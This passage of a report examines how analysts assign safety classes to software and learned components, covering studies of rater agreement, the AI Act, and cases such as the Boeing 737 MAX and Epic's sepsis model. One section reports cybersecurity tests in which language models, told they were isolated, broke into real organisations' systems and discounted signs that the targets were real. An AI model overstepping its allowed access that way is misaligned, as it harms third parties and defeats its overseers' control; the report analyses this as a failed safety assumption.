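The small overlap suggests that both lists were far from complete. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same calculation for the two lists gives

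total failures ≈ 50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

Together the teams listed 83 different failures, so about 64 more would be on neither list. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every failure is equally easy to think of. Obvious failures tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The teams may also describe the same failure in different words, which would make it too high.

Both teams left some failures off their lists. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the teams' work with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, and two were prescriptions that gave the wrong route for the drug.

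The teams had mapped the process correctly. A researcher who shadowed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks, and also watched ward rounds and laboratory work, recorded the same main steps. The teams knew how the antibiotics reached the patient but did not list the possibility of a dose never arriving. Omissions may be easy to overlook because nothing visibly wrong happens. The dangerous failure of the X-ray list is also an omission, since one patient's image goes unread while the screen shows a list of images as usual.

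Incident reports are a less useful standard for judging severity, because each describes what happened to one patient, while the teams were estimating what could happen. The teams gave most failures a severity of five to seven out of ten, whereas staff had recorded the corresponding incidents as causing no harm or minor harm. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams sometimes assumed the worst effects. Analysts are supposed to do this in failure consequence analysis, so the higher scores do not show that the teams were wrong.

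A more basic objection is that FMEA multiplies scores for severity, occurrence and detection, although these scores only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. A failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection gets a risk priority number of 192, the same as one that scores 8, 3 and 8, although the second is far more severe.

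The ASIL table has a similar weakness. ASIL B can result from moderate injuries in an everyday situation (S1, E4, C3) or from fatal injuries in a situation that occurs a few times a year (S3, E2, C3). The software safety classes avoid this problem because analysts never add or multiply ratings to assign a class.

### Agreement on severity and on safeguards

In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (2026), Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario, describe a larger exercise. They met about once a month for three years and compiled 63 ways in which radiotherapy could go wrong, such as planning the treatment on an old scan after the patient has lost weight. Each physicist scored every failure alone. The group then discussed the scores, concentrating on those that differed most, and each physicist could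 choose whether to revise their scores.

Even after discussion, the physicists found it harder to agree on detectability (whether the centre's routine checks would catch a failure) than on how severe the failure would be or how often it would occur. The group reported the spread of scores rather than a standard measure of agreement, and some of that spread was legitimate because the centres use different equipment and procedures.

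This result matters for IEC 62304 because an analyst who counts external risk controls has to make the same kind of judgement, such as whether an emergency doctor or a timer would catch a missed X-ray. In round two of the pod workshop, the groups also agreed on the severity of the collision but not on the other ratings. If this pattern is general, the 2006 rule, which relied on severity and let only hardware lower the class, was probably more reliable than the current rule. It would also have put more software in class C, including software whose safeguards work.

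Rangel and colleagues found that much of the early variation arose because people understood the same failure differently, and that it shrank when the group rewrote vague entries as concrete scenarios. For the X-ray list, this would mean replacing "the list is in the wrong order" with "an X-ray of a collapsed lung from a portable scanner comes last on a busy evening".

The physicists also had to decide how to combine nine sets of scores and how to identify the high-risk failures. They compared the traditional rule, which selects failures with the highest risk priority numbers and any with a severity of 8 or more, with a newer rule from the car industry that gives most weight to severity.

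| Scores used for each failure | High-risk under the traditional rule | High-risk under the newer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine physicists | 24 of 63 | 8 of 63 |
| Highest score that anyone gave | 30 of 63 | 38 of 63 |
| Lowest for occurrence, highest for severity, average for detectability | 30 of 63 | 7 of 63 |

So the same people assessing the same failures could have called anywhere from 7 to 38 of them high-risk. The researchers preferred the newer rule with the scores in the last row because it gave them a short list and clear priorities. The largest number came from taking the most pessimistic opinion on every point, which fits the earlier argument that strict worst-case reasoning puts most components in the top class.

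### Agreement and accuracy under the AI Act

*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024) measured both agreement and accuracy. Sixteen people who worked with AI, seven of them with a legal background, sorted eight AI systems into the four risk categories of the draft AI Act. Four systems were obvious cases from the draft, such as a spam filter, and four came from publications that described them as difficult. Each person classified half of the systems using only extracts from the draft, and the other half with the help of a decision tree of up to 12 questions.

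On the cases meant to be obvious, participants were right 65.6% of the time without the tree and 71.9% with it. Each percentage is based on 32 answers, so the tree's apparent benefit is two more correct answers, 23 instead of 21. Nearly half of the participants who used the tree classified a system that recognises patients' emotions as limited-risk, whereas the researchers classified it as high-risk.

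To measure agreement, Hanif and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Researchers usually want at least 0.8, and treat results between 0.67 and 0.8 as tentative.

| Cases | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Difficult | 0.23 | 0.09 |

All the values are well below the threshold. The tree seems to have improved agreement on the obvious cases, mainly among people without legal training, and reduced it on the difficult ones. With so few people and cases, these changes could be due to chance, but they are consistent with the pod workshop, where written rules did not stop people from interpreting the terms differently. The tree's first question was whether a system could cause "significant harm" to fundamental rights and EU values, and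 participants disagreed about what counts as significant. Users of the decision tree in IEC 62304 also have to interpret terms, such as "hazardous situation" and "unacceptable risk".

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 employees of a large industrial company who used an online tool to classify AI systems under the final AI Act. The researchers watched 11 of them use the tool, and these participants struggled with several legal terms, including "safety component", which the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation define differently. Someone who knows the machinery definition may apply it to the AI Act and get the wrong result without noticing. Several participants also considered how somebody might misuse a system when the question was about its intended use.

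The other 67 used the tool alone, and 21 of them reported difficulty with at least one question. Nine mentioned the question of whether another EU law covers the product and requires an outside assessment. Schnitzer and colleagues did not measure whether people agreed or were right. They collected their data before lawmakers amended the definition of a safety component in 2026, so some difficulties may now be smaller.

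### Uncertain cases are a different measure

Two other figures count cases that one team could not decide, though people cite them in debates about the AI Act as measures of disagreement. Liebl and Klein (2023), in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, looked at 106 AI systems used in ordinary company departments, such as accounting and logistics. Both work for appliedAI, an initiative that promotes the use of AI in European industry. Under the drafts of the Act at the time, they rated 19 systems high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, and found the other 42 (40%) unclear. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been between 18% and 58%.

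Some systems were hard to classify because their descriptions were short, and others because the law was unclear. Liebl and Klein could not tell whether bridge cameras that check passing trains for damage are part of the railway. They also asked whether an AI system with a safety function stops being a safety component if a backup takes over when it fails, which is much like the question about a boiler with a separate gas cut-off. They excluded medical and automotive products, where safety components are especially common. They also asked the European institutions, among other questions, whether different people would agree on the classifications.

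The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) covers 628 German start-ups under the final Act. Five language models, since replaced by newer ones, voted on the risk category of each use case, and two people with relevant expertise reviewed the results. They could not conclusively classify 69 start-ups (11%). One sells battery analysis software, whose category depends on whether a customer uses it for a safety function. The lower percentage does not show that the final law is clearer than the drafts, because the two projects looked at different systems with different methods.

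The models' vote matched the reviewers' label for 501 of the 559 start-ups it could classify, or 89.6%. The institute reports this as accuracy, but the reviewers saw the models' label before choosing their own. That may have made them more likely to accept it, as with radiologists who see an AI's answer first. The reviewers changed 49 start-ups from high-risk to low-risk and none to high-risk. The models may have been too cautious, or the reviewers may have looked less closely at products the models had labelled lower-risk.

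The next table shows which studies tested reliability or validity.

| Study | Did it compare analysts with each other? | Did it compare answers with an outside standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Khastgir and colleagues | Yes, three groups | No |
| The 2009 hospital study | Yes, two teams | No |
| Shebl and colleagues | No | Yes, incident reports |
| Rangel and colleagues | Partly, through the spread of scores | No |
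| Hanif and colleagues | Yes, 16 people | Yes, for the four obvious cases |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | No, it recorded difficulties | No |
| Liebl and Klein | No, it counted unclear cases | No |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe | Only language models with reviewers | No |

### The incentive to choose the cheaper class

The participants in the pod workshop disagreed even though they presumably had nothing to gain from a low rating. A manufacturer can save money with a lower ASIL. For example, ISO 26262 highly recommends an expensive comparison of the software's code with its design model at ASIL C and D, but only recommends it at A and B. Khastgir and colleagues write that the car industry is always driven towards lower ASILs to keep development costs down, and that this bias can make ratings inconsistent. They state the bias as fact and did not measure it.

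Under IEC 62304, class A saves the manufacturer the most work, and the manufacturer also chooses the analyst, describes the product and sets the criteria for acceptable risk.

Disagreement between honest analysts makes this incentive more powerful. Suppose that a proportion q of competent analysts would put a product in class A, and that a manufacturer asks n of them independently. The chance that at least one chooses class A is

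1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one analyst in three would choose class A, a manufacturer has a 33% chance of getting that answer by asking one analyst, and a 70% chance of getting it from at least one of them by asking three, without anyone lying. A manufacturer gains the same advantage by revising its analysis when the result is class C and stopping when it is class A. An auditor who sees only the final document can't tell how many versions came before it.

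Manufacturers also have reasons not to choose too low a class. They may have to produce the missing documents later, when the work is harder, or answer for an injury in court. Liebl and Klein assumed that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk category to avoid legal trouble. But they also heard from suppliers that customers hesitate to use AI at all if it might be high-risk, and in their discussions with European institutions, most of the unclear cases seemed likely to fall into the lower category.

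Compliance for a high-risk product costs enough to matter to a small company. The appliedAI Institute for Europe cites a 2021 estimate, prepared for the European Commission, that a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one such product. Investors had not reacted to these costs by July 2024. High-risk start-ups had raised €7.2 million on average and low-risk ones €5.7 million, although a few very well-funded companies account for much of both figures.

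An analyst's profession can also influence the result, even when no money is involved. In the experiment by Hanif and colleagues, several participants with a background in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited. A company that wanted a low class could therefore avoid choosing analysts with that background.

An independent second team could reveal both honest disagreement and bias, but it would take a lot of staff time. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), quoted by Westgard, estimate in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* that a typical hospital FMEA takes 96 hours of staff time, with eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. Khastgir and colleagues consider a second team impractical for carmakers because of the time and staff it would need. For a single piece of medical software, 96 hours would be little compared with the work that depends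 on the class.

### How far the evidence applies to learned components

None of these studies involved assigning a software safety class to a learned component. The hospital teams and the physicists analysed clinical procedures, and the AI Act studies concerned legal categories. The groups that analysed a driverless pod rated the movements of the whole vehicle, whatever caused them, although the pod would probably rely on learned components to detect pedestrians.

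Analysts may well agree less about learned components than about ordinary software. They have no written specification to derive a list of failures from, and they often have to judge whether a person would catch a mistake, which resembles the judgement the physicists found hardest to agree on. But agreement could be nearly perfect for components that write freely to patients, because analysts would put them all in class C based on the worst imaginable reply.

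A direct test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give ten analysts the same 20 product descriptions, half with learned components and half with handwritten rules that do similar jobs. The analysts would work alone, and the researchers would calculate alpha separately for each half. Each analyst would also write down the worst failure they imagined and every safeguard they counted.

These notes would show where disagreements begin. If the analysts who put the X-ray list in class A assumed a failure would shuffle the list, while those who chose class C assumed it would put a collapsed lung last, manufacturers would need better descriptions of how learned components fail. If both groups assumed the collapsed lung would come last but disagreed about whether the emergency doctor would telephone, someone would need to count how often doctors make those calls at the hospital.

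## Cases in which a classification or its assumptions proved wrong

An accident can show that a class was wrong even if every analyst agreed on it. But a death does not by itself prove misclassification, because class C exists for software whose failure could seriously injure or kill someone. An accident counts as evidence of a wrong class, or of a wrong assumption behind it, only if it meets three conditions:

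1. Somebody recorded a class, or an assumption about the consequences of failure, before the accident.
2. The harm exceeded what the record allowed for.
3. A better analysis could have foreseen this with the knowledge available at the time.

Suppose a patient with a collapsed lung dies while the X-ray waits at the bottom of the sorted list. If the manufacturer had put the software in class A, reasoning that a wrong order could not hurt anyone, the death would meet all three conditions, since an analyst who started from the patient would have foreseen it. If the manufacturer had chosen class C, the same death would point to poor engineering or a poor model, but the classification would have been correct.

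Outsiders can rarely check the first condition. Manufacturers normally keep the software safety class in a technical file that is available to auditors but not to the public. Aviation is more open, because accident investigators publish much of what they find in a manufacturer's safety analysis.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case involves conventional software rather than machine learning. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed shortly after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a wrong reading from one sensor caused the software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down repeatedly.

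Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines tended to pitch the nose up when the wings already met the air at a steep angle. A sensor on each side of the aircraft measures this angle. If the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and either sensor's reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved part of the tail to lower the nose. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

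Aircraft manufacturers classify failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's analysis of the MCAS software in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation "major", even if the software moved the tail as far as it could. That category covers failures that reduce control or redundancy or add to the crew's workload. Boeing then had to show only that the supporting systems met the requirements for a major hazard.

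The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily notice the movement, counter it immediately with the normal controls, need no exceptional skill or strength, and follow memorised procedures. Boeing made the same assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. A manufacturer reasons in the same way when it lowers a software class under IEC 62304 because it expects a user to catch the software's mistakes.

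Boeing tested the rating in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would and observing how pilots reacted when the controls became heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the response to an activation regardless of the cause, so it did not simulate a wrong sensor reading. On the accident flights, the wrong reading also set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed, so the pilots had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first.

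On the Indonesian flight, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few movements. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched off the motor that moves the tail, as the procedure requires, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

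The case meets the first two conditions because Boeing classified the failure as one that would increase pilots' workload, and 346 people died. It also meets the third, because Boeing could have fed a wrong reading into the simulator and let every resulting alert sound. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found the available methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory. Boeing had another chance to reconsider the category in March 2016, when it extended MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots repeated the evaluation in a simulator, and the category stayed the same.

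On the flight before the Indonesian accident, a different crew in the same aircraft met the same fault, switched off the motor and landed safely. However, they had switched the motor back on at one point and left it off only after the problem returned. The NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses on this flight and the two that crashed differed from Boeing's assumptions. Three flights cannot show how often pilots would fail, especially since investigators examined them because of the crashes, but they do show that immediate and correct action could not be taken for granted. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the board had not analysed the pilots' actions, only the gap between what Boeing and the FAA had assumed and what happened.

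The accidents also expose a weakness in the argument that an analyst need not know why a component fails. Boeing tested the right output, but in a situation that was too easy. The description of the situation should include the wrong sensor reading, because it changed what the pilots saw and heard as well as what the software did. The cause of a failure can therefore matter a great deal if it also weakens the safeguard. A blurred X-ray, for example, could mislead both the model that sorts the list and the radiologist who checks it.

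### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car under computer control killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, according to the NTSB's summary of *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. A safety driver sat behind the wheel.

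Investigators found that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). The software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Vehicles and pedestrians move differently, so a path is hard to predict while the classification keeps changing. Uber also had not designed the system to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

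The car had enough time to stop. At the road's speed limit of 45 miles an hour, or about 20 metres per second, it would have been about 113 metres from Herzberg when the radar detected her. By the formula Kaul and colleagues use for missed objects, the car needed to brake at 1.9 metres per second squared, far less than in an emergency stop. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own estimate, but it is consistent with the calculation.

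This could happen without anything in the car breaking, because the system had a functional insufficiency and a person crossing away from a crosswalk was the triggering condition. An analyst could have foreseen that condition, because pedestrians had used that stretch of road before and the nearest crosswalk was about 110 metres away, as Streetsblog USA reports.

Whether anyone misclassified Uber's software is much less clear. No safety classification for it is public, and there may never have been one, since investigators found that Uber's test programme in Arizona had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff. After the crash, Uber explained that its system relied on an attentive operator to intervene, which is the closest thing to a recorded assumption. The safety driver was watching a video and did not intervene in time.

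An ASIL would depend on this assumption. It would be B if almost any test driver would brake in time and D if more than a tenth of them would not. Uber had also weakened the safeguard. Five months before the crash, it reduced the number of test drivers in each car from two to one. It had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking when the car was under computer control, because that braking was not compatible with Uber's driving system. According to Streetsblog USA, the company acknowledged underestimating how difficult the drivers' task would be.

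The crash therefore shows that Uber relied on a poor safeguard and overlooked a foreseeable situation, but not that a component was classified too low. Any analyst who had considered a car driving into a pedestrian would presumably have accepted that the pedestrian could die.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and can trigger an alert. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

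In 2021, an independent validation by University of Michigan researchers found Epic's sepsis prediction model less accurate than the company had claimed. One of the researchers did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little clinical use. A model can therefore pass its developer's test but fail a hospital's because the two tests use different definitions of a missed patient.

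In outside tests at other hospitals, the first model's results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 on a common measure, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. One likely reason is that Epic trains its models on data from a few hospitals before offering them widely, as *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* describes.

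In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | First version | Second version |
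|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a patient with sepsis higher | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alerted patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site, but most alerts were still false. Based on the Michigan figures, 1,000 visits would produce about 25 correct alerts and 163 false ones, and the model would miss 16 patients with sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied from 14 out of 100 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a Michigan hospital that copied Emory's threshold would miss more patients. Epic told Wong and colleagues in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

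For several years it was unclear whether software like this was a medical device. A 2016 US law exempts software that advises clinicians if it meets four criteria, including that clinicians can review the basis for the advice and need not rely mainly on it. TechTarget reported that FDA guidance issued in 2022 listed sepsis prediction tools among the devices the agency should regulate. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm that software is a device function if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician. They note that automation bias increases when clinicians have little time to consider other information.

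On 30 April 2026 the FDA cleared a rival to Epic's model, the *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (FDA, 2026), as a Class II device, the middle of the three US device classes. It is not publicly clear whether the FDA treats Epic's model as a device, and no software safety class for it is public.

The Epic case therefore fails the first condition. It also fails the second, because the validation studies measured accuracy, not injuries. Failure consequence analysis would probably have classified the model correctly, since an undetected case of sepsis can kill. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that each hour of delay in treatment can reduce survival by 8%. But both versions, and even a much better model, would have been class C unless the manufacturer counted clinicians' vigilance as a safeguard. The hospitals' problem was that they did not know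 how well the model worked on their patients, and they could not have learned this from its class.

### TruDi and the limits of adverse-event reports

Surgeons use the TruDi Navigation System to see where their instruments are during operations on the sinuses and the base of the skull. Its distributor, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. By then TruDi had been on the market for about three years, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to *As AI enters the operating room* (Reuters, 2026).

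The reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

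Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but nobody has published the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi about nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would be unchanged. The agency also warns that reports often lack detail, that it sometimes receives several about one incident, and that they cannot establish blame on their own. A later assessment can also differ greatly from the initial count. The agency received at least 16 reports of alleged failures by Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed one event, though the company was judging its own product and declined to explain every incident fully.

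It is also uncertain whether the reported errors involve the learned part. Acclarent said that machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the doctor chooses. To locate an instrument, TruDi instead uses a magnetic field and a sensor in the instrument's tip, according to FDA's July 2023 clearance of version 3. A fault in the path calculation might still affect the displayed position if the two functions are poorly segregated, but no public document shows whether it could.

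A conventional software error can cause the same problem. In September 2023 Acclarent told hospitals to stop using certain curettes (scraping instruments) with one version of TruDi until they had updated the software. The screen showed the tip of the curette in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) attributes this to a change in the software's design and does not mention AI. The possible harms it lists include leaking cerebrospinal fluid, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull.

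By 2023, the manufacturer recognised that a wrong position on the screen could seriously injure a patient. That would support class C for the software that displays the position, but the class in the manufacturer's file is not public. Both clearances describe TruDi as a Class II device, but its software safety class can't be inferred from that. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the analysts chose too low a class, whether they chose class C and the software failed anyway, or whether their work played no part in the injuries. A court's protective order covers some of the evidence in the lawsuits, so more might become public at a trial.

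Reuters cites research that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Early recalls suggest that manufacturers tested too little before release, but that could happen with a device of any class, so the recalls do not establish whether the classifications were wrong.

### Tests that were not isolated

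Any estimate of the worst harm a component could cause depends on an assumption about what it can reach. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an account of cybersecurity tests in which this assumption was wrong. The testers asked language models to break into practice targets and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. In four incidents the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

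Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an earlier account, says that such a test "may appear to be low-risk" because everything in it is fictional. The worst output of an isolated test is a successful attack on an invented company, but if the test has an open connection, the same output can harm a real one. An analyst who listed every action the model might take could still have underestimated the harm by describing the model's environment incorrectly.

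The incidents meet the three conditions for a wrong assumption, although no safety class was involved. The testers had written the assumption into the models' instructions, the intrusions went beyond anything a closed exercise could cause, and Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem. Anthropic also judged that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it believes the incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended.

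A hospital could make a similar mistake with the X-ray list. Its staff might test a new model on what they believe is a separate copy of the list. If changes to that copy can also reorder the list radiologists use, the test could delay a patient's diagnosis.

### When a class may be too high

Over-classification is harder to document because no accident report follows when a useful tool is delayed or never released. The equivalent test would require a recorded high class, a worst credible harm that did not justify that class, and evidence that the class delayed or prevented a useful product.

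US rules on software that advises clinicians may be an example. The 2021 viewpoint paper *Clinical Decision Support and New Regulatory Frameworks for Medical Devices* argued that the requirements were not always proportionate to a tool's risk. Critics later petitioned the FDA against its 2022 guidance. The agency rejected the petition in January 2025 and defended its position, but loosened some of the same rules a year later, according to National Law Review.

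A tool that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options still does not qualify for the exemption in the 2016 law, but Faruq and Deoras explain that the agency no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. Their examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history, and software that estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency still regulates the second tool if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, because the clinician has too little time to review the basis for the prediction.

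The tools did not become safer in January 2026, so at least one of the two policies set the wrong level of regulation for them, though it is not obvious which. A wrong antibiotic can kill an allergic patient, so an analyst who looked only at the worst harm would give the tool a high safety class. The change concerns which products the agency regulates, not software safety classes, and it does not show that the old policy kept any particular tool from patients.

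Assigning a high risk class could itself do harm. For example, a manufacturer of the stroke chatbot that Marsfeldt and colleagues describe might leave out the self-harm alert to keep the chatbot out of class IIb, but nobody has shown that a manufacturer made this choice.

The file number of Bayesian Health's sepsis tool indicates that the company applied in 2025, so the review lasted at least four months. Delay alone is not evidence of over-classification, because a tool that can miss a fatal illness warrants some review, however useful it is.

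Of these cases, only the 737 MAX had a recorded safety category that was too low. The table lists the assumption that failed in each case, as far as the public record shows.

| Case | Does it meet the three conditions? | Premise that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | Outside safeguards hold when the part fails. The wrong reading that triggered MCAS also distracted the pilots. |
| Uber's test car | Not shown, because no class is public and Uber's assumption is on record only from after the crash | Failures can be described in advance, and outside safeguards hold. The design left out people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the driver was not watching. |
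| Epic sepsis model | No, because no class is public and the studies did not measure injuries | Failures can be described in advance. Epic and the researchers disagreed about which patients the model had missed. |
| TruDi | Impossible to judge from the public record | None established |
| Cybersecurity tests | Yes, for an assumption but not for a class | The worst harm can be bounded from the intended use. The tests could reach real systems. |
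| Single-recommendation tools in the US | Not shown, because no delayed product is documented | Competent analysts reach the same class, and it stays right. The agency changed its policy although the tools had not changed. |

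## Other ways to decide how much assurance a learned component needs

Most of the assumptions that failed in these cases were about people and surroundings, such as what pilots would notice, whether a test driver was watching, or what a test machine could reach. A software safety class rests on similar assumptions, which analysts usually make before anyone has used the product. Other ways to decide how much assurance a component needs, meaning how much evidence that it is safe enough, either require fewer of these assumptions or replace them with measurements.

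### Class C unless somebody proves otherwise

IEC 62304 puts software in class C if the manufacturer does not classify it, and the Johner Institute advises manufacturers to leave it there. They can then skip the two of the institute's seven classification steps that set the class of the whole system and of each part. They still need a hazard analysis, because every medical device requires one.

The two analysts of the X-ray list would then have no reason to disagree. The manufacturer would document the architecture, verify each unit and write the detailed designs regardless of whether a failure shuffles the list or puts a collapsed lung last. It would gain nothing by asking three analysts in the hope that one chooses class A. To get class A, it would need evidence, such as a test in which readers catch 29 out of 29 of the model's misses.

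The burden falls mainly on makers of products that could hardly hurt anyone. The Johner Institute considers it small because it regards IEC 62304 as the minimum a professional developer should do, not best practice. That is plausible for an established manufacturer, but less so for a two-person firm whose software prints appointment letters.

A more serious weakness is that a complete class C file may contain little information about when a learned component goes wrong. If every product is in the top class, the class no longer helps a manufacturer decide which one deserves the most attention. The planned two-level edition would have the same problem if manufacturers always chose the higher level.

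### How the AI is used, and how well anyone can check it

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, uses two criteria, the AI's role in keeping people safe and whether engineers have methods for assuring that kind of technology. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

A safety function here is one that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. The closest equivalent in the X-ray department is the separate timer that brings forward any image left unread for an hour. The table gives the six usage levels, with an invented example of each.

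| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, and the function can make decisions automatically | AI decides which unread images the timer brings forward |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, but without automated decisions | AI checks the timer for faults and reports them |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | AI helps programmers write the timer's code |
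| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that cannot | AI helps programmers write a display of waiting times |
| C | Not part of a safety function, but can affect one indirectly | AI changes how often the timer has to step in |
| D | Not part of a safety function, and segregation and control of its behaviour prevent any effect on one | AI drafts the department's newsletter in a sealed-off part of the server |

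The other axis has three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the extra requirements and methods needed. For Class III they can do neither. One product may contain technology from several classes. The ordinary code libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

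Combining the axes gives four results:

- Class I technology can follow existing standards at every usage level.
- Class II technology at levels A1 to C needs an additional set of requirements, which the developer works out for the level concerned.
- Class III technology at levels A1 to C has no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough, at least as of 2024.
- Any technology at level D can follow existing standards.

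At levels A1 to C the AI may learn only during development. At level D it may go on learning in use.

The third result has no counterpart in IEC 62304, where Class C requires more documents but never leads to the conclusion that nobody yet knows how to assure the component. A manufacturer who puts a model in Class III reaches that conclusion, and has to change the technology or move the model to a less critical role.

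If the hospital relies on the timer, the model that sorts the X-ray list is at level C, because each urgent image the model leaves low on the list is one more that the timer has to catch. The report gives almost the same example, an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. Running the model on a separate server would not lower it to level D. If the hospital has no timer and relies on the model to get urgent images read within the hour, the model is the safety function, at level A1. In both cases the result depends on whether the network is Class II or III. Two specialists could easily disagree about that, and the report does not settle it because it calls its table an example.

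Level D is attractive because the technology class no longer matters there. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that forecasts how a hydrogen leak will spread during ship refuelling, so that control room operators can react sooner. Its developers classify it as level D because a conventional emergency shutdown system works independently of the AI. They accept that a fault in monitoring the AI may trigger unnecessary action, but argue that it cannot compromise safety.

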